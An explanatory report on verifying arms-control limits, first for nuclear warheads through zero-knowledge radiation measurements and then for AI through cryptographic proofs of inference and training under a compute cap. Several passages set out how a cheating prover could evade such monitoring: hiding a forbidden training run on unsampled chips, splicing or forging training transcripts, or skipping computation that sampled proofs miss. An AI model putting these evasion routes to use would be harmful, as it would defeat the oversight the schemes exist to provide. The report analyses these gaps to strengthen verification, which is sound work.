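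The remedy is to let the preload fluctuate too, which happens naturally if the prover makes it with neutrons. The variances of independent counts add, so the first detector has a variance of 700 + 300 and the second 200 + 800. Both counts therefore have a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the result has the same distribution whatever is in the container. The verifier could have produced equivalent numbers with a random-number generator, which is the formal test of zero knowledge.

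### Simulations and metal cubes

Glaser, Barak and Goldston first tried the method in computer simulations of the British Test Object, a 19 cm ball of concentric shells that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. It contains 7.75 kg of tungsten and no nuclear material. To simulate cheating, they replaced the tungsten with lead of the same shape. With *N*max at 1,000 and a test that rejected 5 per cent of genuine items, they found that 60 to 65 detectors were enough to miss fewer than 1 per cent of the fakes. In a talk at Los Alamos, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) also showed simulations with up to 5,000 counts per detector, including one with only 543 g of the tungsten (7 per cent) removed.

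Isotopes are harder to check because 14 MeV neutrons interact in much the same way with different isotopes of a heavy element, so a fake made from the wrong grade of plutonium might pass. Glaser and Goldston proposed adding a second beam at about 300 keV, where the isotopes behave differently. They simulated this on an 8 cm plutonium ball, lowering the share of plutonium-239 from 93.7 to 81.2 per cent.

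In 2016 Philippe and colleagues built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. A pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood stood in for the warhead, with seven bubble detectors in a row behind it. They exposed each object ten times for about four minutes and added up the counts, which gave an *N*max of 1,191.

| Inspected object | Chance that an identical object would deviate as much |
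|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

A test that rejects anything below 5 per cent would have caught the last fake, while a limit of 1 per cent would have let it through. But the 5 per cent limit would also reject one genuine item in twenty, and those would need to be measured again.

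The experiment used only one angle and one neutron energy. Part of the noise in its results also depended on the object, because the team had prepared the negative from ten images of the reference object, and the random errors in those images carried over into the preloads. A prover could make this part as small as it liked by taking more images beforehand.

### The physical hash

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), addressed the weakness by using isotopes. The method relies on nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs gamma rays at a few precise energies, different for each isotope, and then emits gamma rays. A gamma-ray beam passes through the warhead and strikes a foil that the prover has made from the same isotopes as the warhead, in amounts it keeps secret.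 The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the fewer gamma rays at that isotope's energies reach the foil, and the fewer the foil emits at those energies. The detectors are shielded so that they measure only gamma rays from the foil.

The reading depends on both the warhead and the foil, so a verifier who doesn't know the foil cannot infer the warhead's design from it. But she can compare the reading with that of a reference warhead measured through the same foil. Repeating this at several angles also tests the shape, which is why Kemp and colleagues call the method isotopic tomography. *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting* (Murphy, 2016) reports that in simulations of the Soviet warhead from the Black Sea experiments, two 21-second measurements caught a set of standard fakes with over 99.9 per cent probability.

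The researchers call the reading a physical hash. It is weaker than a digital hash because the foil's glow changes smoothly with the amount of material, so anyone who learns what is in the foil can estimate what is in the warhead.

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tested the method on thin plates of depleted uranium between sheets of plastic, with the plastic standing in for explosive. In the fakes, lead replaced some or all of the uranium, with the mass per unit area matched to within 1 per cent. The alarm was set at a difference of three standard deviations from the reference. Three all-lead fakes scored 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7, and one with half its uranium replaced scored 4.6. The genuine object, measured again the next day, scored 1.7. Measuring each object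 took about an hour.

A real warhead is much thicker, and measuring it with the same equipment would take several orders of magnitude longer. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million would need 15 to 20 minutes per angle for one thick uranium design and about five hours for the worst plutonium design. They concede that the method is not zero-knowledge, because the verifier sees the full spectrum from the foil. Uranium glows at several energies, and each gives an equation that relates the warhead to the foil. With enough equations and some approximations, the verifier might solve for both. The prover can prevent this by placing extra plates of unknown thickness in front of the warhead, so that she can calculate only an upper limit.

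### Slow neutrons

Danagoulian's group then turned to slow neutrons, which heavy isotopes also absorb at characteristic energies. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) simulated a plutonium pit behind a mask shaped so that every part of the beam crosses the same total thickness. The pit and mask together gave the same image as a flat plate. When reactor-grade plutonium replaced the weapon-grade metal, about 100,000 neutrons were enough to reveal the swap with high confidence. But explosives block slow neutrons. A layer 6.5 cm thick lets through about one in a thousand, so the prover would have to take the warhead apart and present the bare pit.

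Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, tested a simpler version on a real beam, with a secret filter instead of a shaped mask. A cylinder that was 90 per cent molybdenum and 10 per cent tungsten by length stood in for weapon-grade plutonium, and each measurement took about five minutes. The system rejected two cylinders with the wrong proportions. A box with the same thickness along the beam passed head-on but failed when turned by 45 or 90 degrees, while the genuine object passed at all three angles. Turning would not expose every fake, because two hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different radii give the same signal at every angle unless the verifier also moves them off centre.

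Engel and Danagoulian aim to protect the most useful information, and they say they do not claim a zero-knowledge proof. They calculate that with a filter containing 1.8 kg of plutonium, the verifier could narrow the pit's mass only to a range from zero to more than a critical mass.

Their experiment needed a 15-metre beamline at a research accelerator. *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (2026) describes a portable system with a two-metre flight path. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues have added a circuit of discrete analogue components that hides all of the spectrum except the counts in chosen energy windows. This circuit is also an information barrier, but a much simpler one than the cabinet of computers meant for Mayak. Philippe, Barak and Glaser had described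 the general trade-off between a complex machine that can give a one-word answer and a simple detector whose complicated output may reveal more than the prover intended.

### Where does the genuine warhead come from?

All these methods show only that two objects are the same. In September 2014 a panel of specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control met at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, to examine the protocol. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, point out that the declared items would also match one another if they were all empty containers. The panel saw no way to avoid needing a warhead that the verifier already accepts as genuine. This protocol also requires that warhead to be available at every inspection and kept under guard the whole time.

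Supporters usually propose taking a reference warhead at random from a deployed missile. Hecla and Danagoulian would take several from different missiles and compare them with one another. A state could defeat that check only by putting identical dummies on many of its missiles, which would weaken its own deterrent. This is a good answer for deployed weapons, but it does not help with a type that exists only in storage. Vavrek and colleagues consider the whole question open because answering it requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

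In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose a way to check warheads without a reference warhead. They object that the verifier cannot be sure a reference warhead is real, that its secrets may leak, and that it covers only one design. A neutron source makes the uranium-235 in the inspected warhead fission. The neutrons that come out pass through a polyethylene wall with 400 holes, 60 per cent of them filled in a pattern that only the prover knows. This scrambles the image before it reaches an array of 1,024 bubble detectors. A neural network trained on simulated warheads and fakes takes the detector counts and outputs 1 or 0.

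So far this exists only in simulation, and the paper gives no error rate. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) likewise reported that the project had completed only its first step. The fakes either had uranium at about half the proper enrichment or were missing 4 kg of it. Loose pieces of uranium with the mass and enrichment of a real core counted as genuine. Lyu and colleagues intended this, to show that the network ignores the design, but it makes the method an attribute check that can show only that there is enough fissile material for a chain reaction. The counts also dropped visibly when uranium was missing, so a verifier who sees them may learn roughly how much there is. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* explores running such a network on encrypted measurements. Either way, both sides would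 again have to trust the software that produces the verdict.

### When something goes wrong

The 2014 protocol protects the prover's secret only if the items being compared match. If the prover cheats and the verifier picks a pairing that exposes the mismatch, a residual image appears and leaks information about the secret. John Finney of University College London told Physics World that this was a "nice twist" because it gives the prover another reason to be honest. But the same leak can happen by accident when the prover is honest.

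Marleau and colleagues list several ways the method could leak secrets. If a container is slightly out of line, some detectors show too many bubbles and their neighbours too few, which reveals the edges of internal parts. If the neutron generator stops early, part of the preload remains visible, and if it never starts, the verifier sees the whole negative. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many. The verifier will also want to see the system reject a known fake, since otherwise she has little evidence that it is measuring anything. But if she knows the fake's image, she can subtract it from the result and recover the warhead's image.

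Genuine warheads also differ slightly because of machining and age. For the slow-neutron method, Engel and Danagoulian calculate that differences of less than a millimetre, or less than ten years in age, should not cause a false alarm, but only the weapons laboratories know how large the real differences are. For the bubble detectors, Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest that the prover shuffle the tubes before anyone counts the bubbles. The statistical test needs only the counts, not which tube each came from, so the verifier might learn that two warheads differ but not where. The Sandia panel had the same idea, but cautioned that the spread of the counts might still reveal something.

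For larger accidents, Glaser and Goldston propose a physical commitment. A camera photographs the detectors after the exposure, and the film stays undeveloped while the prover examines the detectors in private. If they show only *N*max and noise, the prover releases them, and the verifier compares them with the film to check that nobody has altered them. This protects an honest prover well, but a cheating prover who sees an unlucky pairing could blame a misalignment and refuse to release the result, so the two sides would need to agree on a limit on refusals. The Sandia panel thought that any right to withhold results would weaken the verifier's random choice.

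The detectors' sensitivity must not drift between the preload and the measurement, and the verifier must not be able to tell old bubbles from new ones. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes that the verifier make the detectors and record how each one scatters laser light. That pattern should be impossible to copy, so the verifier could tell if the prover had swapped a detector.

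### From warheads to software

Many of these difficulties disappear with digital files. Unlike two warheads, two copies of a model are identical to the last bit. A file does not age or become misaligned with a beam, and a hash commits the prover to its exact contents without undeveloped film. Repetition is also much faster. The Sandia panel doubted that anyone could make many more than tens of measurements on each warhead, each taking tens of minutes to hours, whereas a computer can run a simple digital protocol many times in seconds. An honest prover never fails such a protocol by chance, so one wrong answer proves fraud.

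The basic method of commitment and random challenge carries over from digital proofs to warheads. The panel noticed that the record of the original digital proofs convinces nobody except the verifier, because she could have made it up. That would be unwelcome in a treaty, since governments usually want to show allies and the public that a check succeeded.

The neutron beam ties the proof to the object being inspected. A digital proof has no such tie to the machines in question, so the prover could base it on forged records. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harm in advance. Even for warheads, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) treats digital declarations as a complement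 to other ways of verifying a treaty. AI models can also be copied exactly, so a state that deletes one in front of inspectors may have kept any number of copies, whereas dismantling a warhead leaves the state with one fewer.

The larger difference is that a warhead treaty counts objects of known types, so it helps to know that one object is the same as another, whereas a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP limits how many operations a training run may use. There is no genuine reference run to compare with. Lawful runs can differ in every detail, and a forbidden run can be identical to a lawful one up to the point where the lawful one stops. Comparison is useful for some narrower rules, such as a requirement that a data centre run only approved models, or that the model in use be the one the verifier tested. Comparing hashes can settle that, although even a trivial change to a single weight produces a different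 hash. To enforce the cap, the prover has to show that the whole computation began and ended as declared, and how many operations it took.

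## How does a zero-knowledge proof of an AI computation work, and what does it cost?

Proving that a finished model gave a certain reply to a certain prompt is easier than proving a whole training run, and cryptographers began there. A verifier could use such proofs to check that a data centre serves only approved models. In 2024 a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters (individual weights) took almost 15 minutes. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, which needs about nine seconds of H100 GPU time per request for a model with 400 billion parameters. That is still 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally.

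### From a model to equations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a series of layers, and ends with a score for every token that could come next. This is a forward pass. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights and adds up the results. To prove a forward pass:

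1. The prover publishes a commitment to the weights, once per model.
2. It runs the model and commits to the trace, which is the record of all the intermediate numbers.
3. Both sides write each layer as equations that the trace must satisfy. The equations use whole numbers in a finite field, where results wrap round at a large prime as hours do at twelve.
4. The prover shows that the equations hold, and the verifier checks this proof without repeating the computation.

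The check can be shorter than the computation because the verifier chooses random numbers. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by the secret weights W, and the prover claims that the result is Y (semicolons separate the rows):

X = [1 2; 1 3], W = [2 1; 3 4], Y = [8 9; 11 13]

After the prover has committed to all three, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. Adding twice the second row of X to the first gives a single row, (3, 8). Adding three times the second column of W to the first gives a single column, (5, 15). Doing both to Y gives a number, 8 + 3 × 9 + 2 × (11 + 3 × 13) = 135. If Y is right, the row times the column must give the same number, and it does: 3 × 5 + 8 × 15 = 135. If the prover had claimed 14 instead of 13, Y would have given 141. A false Y passes only if the random numbers make its errors cancel. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these numbers from about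 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so this practically never happens.

In a real model the row and the column have thousands of entries. A protocol called sumcheck shortens the sum. Here it has two terms, 15 and 120. The prover draws a straight line through the row's two entries, 3 + 5*k*, and another through the column's, 5 + 10*k*. It sends their product:

15 + 55k + 50k²

The verifier checks that the values at *k* = 0 and *k* = 1 add up to 135, then picks a random *k*, say 4, where the formula gives 1,035. That leaves one multiplication to check, 23 × 45 = 1,035. The 45 is a combination of the four secret weights, −3 × 2 − 9 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 12 × 4, and the commitment scheme lets the prover show that the 45 is correct without revealing the weights. Each round halves the number of terms. In Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model that Solberg uses, each token's list has 5,120 numbers, so the sum takes 13 rounds.

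The 23 is a claim about the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so the verifier can repeat the check layer by layer from the reply back to the prompt. In a zero-knowledge version, the prover also adds random masks, because even the 45 and the formula's coefficients would reveal something about the weights.

The prover and verifier don't have to be in contact during the proof. The prover can derive each random number from a hash of everything it has sent so far, which makes the proof a file that anyone, including allies and the public, can check later. This also lets a dishonest prover retry repeatedly in private, so each attempt must have a tiny chance of success. Solberg puts that chance at about 2⁻¹⁰³.

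### Why softmax and rounding are expensive

Some steps in a layer are not sums or products. In attention, the model scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

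There is no efficient way to compute an exponential in a finite field, so the prover uses a lookup instead. A public table lists the correct output for every allowed input, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used is in the table. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with 40 attention heads each, and each head compares every token with itself and all earlier ones, using one exponential per comparison. A text of 4,096 tokens therefore takes about 21 billion exponentials. The number grows with the square of the length, and by 16,384 tokens attention accounts for about half of Solberg's proving work. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model one layer at a time, also found attention to be the bottleneck.

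Rounding is simpler, but a model does it constantly, because multiplying and adding produce larger numbers than the next step can take. To divide 1,035 by 16 and drop the remainder, the prover supplies the quotient, 64, and the remainder, 11. The verifier checks that 16 × 64 + 11 = 1,035 and that the remainder is between 0 and 15. Without the second check, the prover could claim a quotient of 60 and a remainder of 75. Rounding takes a chip almost no work, but in a proof each rounding adds more committed numbers and another lookup. Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion lookups for one text of 16,384 tokens.

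Another risk is that an equation can hold in a finite field, where numbers wrap around, and still be false for ordinary numbers. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, which is fast because each number fits in one machine word. But some sums inside the model can exceed a billion, so he has to prove limits on every quantity to show that none can wrap. Older systems used much larger primes, which avoid the problem but make each operation slower.

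### The model that runs and the model in the proof

AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the software and with how many requests the chip handles together. If one token comes out differently, every later token can change too. A proof needs a function with exactly one right answer, so most proof systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers.

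The replacement behaves slightly differently. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text collection. His versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so the loss of quality seems small. He reports that FlashProve's version picks a different token from the original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If these differences were independent, fewer than one reply in a thousand would match the original for 100 tokens, even at the lower rate.

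A state that kept its usual software could therefore rarely prove that a long reply was exact. It would have to run the whole-number version throughout its data centres, or the treaty would have to allow a margin of error. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) allows a margin of error. The data centre runs its normal software and records the numbers that pass between blocks of the computation. Afterwards it proves that each block in a random sample is correct to within a margin based on the known rounding error. In tests on five models, honest computation never fell outside the margin in about 3.8 million checks.

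This gives a weaker guarantee because, at the default settings, a prover could skip just under half of the computation for every reply, or replace just under half of the tokens, and all its proofs would still pass. Lowering that limit from a half to a tenth requires 2,073 samples per proof instead of 315 and takes about 6.6 times as much work.

Song also found a leak in the whole-number approach. If an honest prover sometimes cannot produce a proof because the two versions disagree, each failure reveals a little about the model's hidden numbers. Under a treaty, such a failure would also be hard to distinguish from cheating.

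### What proofs have cost

ZKML (2024) translated models into equations for a general-purpose proof system. zkLLM, also from 2024, was much faster because it used sumcheck for the matrices, a special lookup method for the rest, and a GPU (the type of chip most AI runs on). The table also includes zkGPT, with figures from Solberg.

| System | Date | Model | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
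| ZKML | 2024 | 81 million parameters | About an hour | CPUs |
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes | One GPU |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds | CPU |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 221–226 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | One H100 |
| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 |
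| FlashProve-Next | November 2026 | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds, sampled blocks only | One RTX 6000D |

The rows are not directly comparable because the texts, chips and guarantees differ. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

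Other groups are working on the same problem. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company Attestable published early results in August 2026 from a single H100, with a limit of 16,000 tokens and whole-number arithmetic in the matrix multiplications. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Zhejiang University, the Chinese company Ant Group and other Chinese institutions. So neither the United States nor China would depend on the other for the basic technique.

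Much faster checks exist if the prover doesn't need to keep anything secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, then tested an alternative that commits to the whole trace in 5.8 milliseconds. The verifier picks a path through the network and sees the actual numbers along it, including some of the weights, so a state could not use this method for a secret model.

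### What FlashProve proves

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of the weights. The prover works on the roughly 17 billion parameters a token uses, which is one reason the cost is so low for such a large model. FlashProve's proofs also hide the weights, whereas Solberg's only show that the computation was correct.

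*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the prover takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights and can then use that commitment for about 16 million requests. Each proof is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model with standard software on eight H100s, or 94 times at the heaviest load.

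The team also used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the protocol has completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. They used it again to prove that a slow reference verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness result. The faster verifier for daily use gave the same result as the reference verifier on every test proof. These checks matter more than usual because, as Constantin reports, Anthropic's model Claude helped to build the system.

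These results cover the protocol, but the software could still contain mistakes. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, and people have to compare them by hand. Nobody has formally verified the prover program. A bug in it could make proofs fail, or could leak the weights if the program generated its random masks badly, so a state would want to examine that program most closely.

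FlashProve also checks less than its speed suggests. It accepts requests of at most 1,024 tokens. According to Solberg, each proof by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that chatbots usually make among likely tokens. It also passes a reply that the prover has cut short. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices and where the reply ends.

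### Hiding the architecture

A zero-knowledge proof hides the numbers in the equations, but the verifier has to know the equations to understand what has been proved. A model with 64 layers has different equations from one with 48, so a standard proof reveals the number of layers, their width and the type of attention. This did not matter in the tests, because the designs of Llama and Qwen are public, but a state might want to keep its own designs secret.

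To hide the model's design, the prover can treat it as secret data. It commits to a description of the design along with the weights, and uses equations general enough for any model up to an agreed maximum size. It fills the unused space with dummy values, so a small model takes as much computation to prove as one of the maximum size. The size of the proof, the time it takes and the choice of layers to sample must not depend on the design either. Song has worked out much of this, including a way to check the hidden description inside each proof. But he has postponed hiding which architecture a model uses, and his current system still reveals the rough dimensions of ordinary models.

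### Auditing requests at random

Proving every reply would take too many GPUs. At FlashProve's overhead, 100 GPUs making proofs can keep up with little more than one GPU serving requests. The verifier would instead ask for proofs of a random sample of requests that the data centre has already committed to.

zkLLM needs about 803 GPU-seconds per proof for its model with 13 billion parameters, so 100 GPUs can make about 11,000 proofs a day (100 × 86,400 / 803). If a share *p* of requests is non-compliant, the sampling formula gives a probability of (1 − *p*)¹¹⁰⁰⁰ that all of them pass, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.03 per cent. After a day without a failure, the verifier can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.03 per cent of requests were non-compliant.

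*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a time of 221 to 226 seconds for a batch of 24 requests, or about 9.3 GPU-seconds per request.

| System | GPU-seconds per proof | Proofs a day on 100 GPUs | Largest non-compliant share after a clean day |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 803 | 11,000 | 0.03% |
| Sable | 92.5 | 93,000 | 0.003% |
| FlashProve | 9.3 | 930,000 | 0.0003% |

The improvement is large, even though the proofs cover different models and lengths of text. A state that secretly used a forbidden model for one request in a thousand would be almost certain to fail an audit within a day. But if only ten requests in a billion used a forbidden model, 930,000 checks would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding any of them.

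Audits on this scale also make it essential to hide the weights. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a small random part of the encoded weights, and he calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all of them. At 93,000 proofs a day, the verifier would have that many in about five hours. He intends the system for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's commitment would last about 17 days at the rate in the table, and then the prover would need another 39 minutes to make a new one.

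The request is harder to keep secret. These systems were designed mainly for a customer who already has the prompt and the reply, but a rival state must not see what another country's officials or armed forces ask their models. A treaty version would have to hide the prompt and the reply and prove that they match a hash the verifier already holds. The extra work is probably modest, since Solberg estimates 2.8 millionths of a second for each 64-byte step of the hash function he uses.

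### One computation among many

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. In one such use that Razzaq lists, regulators would confirm that hardware is serving a model rather than training one. A proof of inference cannot establish this by itself, because it shows only that one computation gives the claimed result, not what else the same machines did.

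The data centre with 100,000 H100s could serve approved models on half of its chips and give a valid proof for every request the verifier picked. The other half, running at half speed, could carry out a forbidden run and reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 11 hours. The verifier samples only requests, so this run would never appear in the sample.

Digital proofs are also not tied to particular machines, and Song's proofs show only that the prover has a correct trace. A state could train on the monitored chips and later compute the traces it needed on other machines. To rule this out, the verifier needs an independent record of the data centre's activity, such as hashes from network taps, which it could also check by re-running the computations in a sealed facility. It also needs to know how much work the chips could have done, to check whether the declared requests account for all of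 it. A declared training run needs a different proof, covering every update to the weights.

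## Can a state prove that a training run stayed under a compute limit?

No state could prove today that a training run stayed under a compute limit. Cryptographers can produce proofs of training for very small models, but proving every operation of a large run would take hundreds of thousands of times as much computing as the run itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed checking random samples of a run, which would take less computing, and estimated that a proof of concept was about three years away. Even with a working proof, the treaty's drafters would face the hard question of whose computing counts toward the limit, because most new models build on older ones.

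### Counting the operations

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The model processes a batch of text, and an algorithm called the optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. In a dense model, where each token passes through all the weights, a short formula gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass (backpropagation), which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four more. The formula leaves out smaller computations, such as attention's comparisons between tokens.

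Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Meta's own figure. That is nearly four times the 10²⁵ threshold that the EU's AI Act uses to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and 38 times the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴. The EU relies on developers to report their own totals.

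Under the cap, a dense model of Llama's size could train on about 410 billion tokens, while one with 8 billion parameters could train on 21 trillion. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters each token uses count toward the cap. The Chinese model Kimi K2 has roughly a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token, so it could train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, 31 times as many as a dense model of the same size.

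A treaty would also have to define what counts as an operation. Chips often recompute intermediate results because fetching stored ones would be slower. As Baker and colleagues point out, the hardware therefore performs more operations than the formula counts. This matters if the verifier estimates the total from outside. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest converting a data centre's energy use into an approximate number of operations, but warn that this may catch only large violations. The conversion is rough because a chip may do useful work at anything from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its peak speed, depending on the task.

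### Proving that a hidden total is below the cap

A state can prove that its total is under the cap without revealing the total, which a rival could use to judge how much effort went into one model. Suppose the cap is 100 and the total is 83, in units of 10²² operations. The state commits to 83 and to the remaining 17, writing each as seven binary digits (1010011 and 0010001). It then proves that every hidden digit is 0 or 1 and that the two numbers add up to 100.

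Seven binary digits can express only the numbers from 0 to 127. If the total were 103, the gap would be 100 − 103 = −3. In a finite field, −3 becomes a number just below the prime, which needs far more than seven digits. The verifier therefore learns that the total is at most 100 and nothing else.

This proof is tiny and takes almost no time, but it shows only that the committed number is below the cap, not that the number is true. The difficult part is showing that the 83 matches what the chips did.

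### Re-running parts of the training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes verifying compute limits with records kept by the chips. Built-in software on each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory. The prover would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the prover would have to match each saved copy to a transcript that leads to those weights. The transcript would also show how much compute the run had used. A saved copy that matched no transcript would point to an undeclared run.

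Sampling works well if the forbidden run is spread over many chips. If it used 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those 1,000 about 95 per cent of the time. But a run on all 100,000 chips could finish within hours, so chips that saved their weights once a day might have no record of it. Shavit also acknowledged that many chips already sold lacked the security features the scheme needs.

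Shavit drew on proof-of-learning, a 2021 method, to check transcripts. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result roughly matches. According to Baker and colleagues, a match shows that the declared steps lead to the declared weights, but not that the prover took those steps. A forger might join parts of different runs, so that only the few joins would fail a check, or might choose the data or starting weights to produce a result fixed in advance.

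Proof-of-training-data, from 2023, adds tests against such forgeries. The prover must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from random numbers it cannot control. The verifier also checks that each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it saw most recently, as genuine models do. The rule on starting weights is especially important for a compute cap, because without it a state could train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, declare only the last quarter of the run and present the partly trained model as its starting point.

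A state could also forge the training code. The program could overwrite the weights with finished ones hidden in the "training data", and anyone who re-ran it would get a perfect match. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier accept only code with the standard structure of training, with each part isolated from the rest. They concede that these defences are rules of thumb that have had only limited testing, and that someone may find new attacks.

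Re-running the training takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but a trusted person or machine has to handle the secret weights and data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that, with a trusted auditor, training and checking a very simple model took 7 seconds in total on a task that other researchers had used to test zero-knowledge proofs.

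### What a full proof would cost

A zero-knowledge proof of training must cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimiser's changes to the weights at every step. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning, on models with tens of millions of parameters. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) describes a proof for logistic regression, a statistical method much simpler than a neural network. On a 4 GB dataset, the proof had an overhead of about 4,000 times.

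Training is harder to prove for neural networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a language model with 13 billion parameters, but this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights. A full training run might have 100,000 steps.

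Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that full proofs would multiply the computation needed to train a large model by about 5 × 10⁵. Proving a run at the cap would then take 5 × 10²⁹ operations, or more than 300 years in a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed.

A prover can avoid the work of proving every training step by proving something about the finished model instead. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats such proofs as a separate class. In Liang and colleagues' system, the prover commits to a model, the auditor chooses texts, and the prover proves how well the model predicts them. For the parts of the computation they tested, the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. They call this a proof of training, but it does not examine the training steps, so the computation it needs does not depend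 on how many there were. It therefore cannot show whether a model took 10²³ or 10²⁵ operations to train.

Another way is to prove only a random sample of the steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that do this for customers who pay a company to train a model. The 2026 design extends the idea to the largest dense models.

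### The 2026 design

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine sampling with records that the prover cannot change later:

1. Before training, the prover writes a full specification of one training step, including the model's layers, the rounding rules and the way to choose each batch. It publishes a single hash that commits it to this specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification stays private.
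2. The prover makes training deterministic, so that repeating a step gives exactly the same bits.
3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The prover publishes the resulting Merkle roots in a chain, each linked to the one before.
4. Network taps hash the data that passes between servers. Without this independent record, the prover could invent consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
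5. Before training, the verifier commits to a secret random number. It reveals the number only after the prover's record is final, and the number decides which steps, layers and values the prover must prove.
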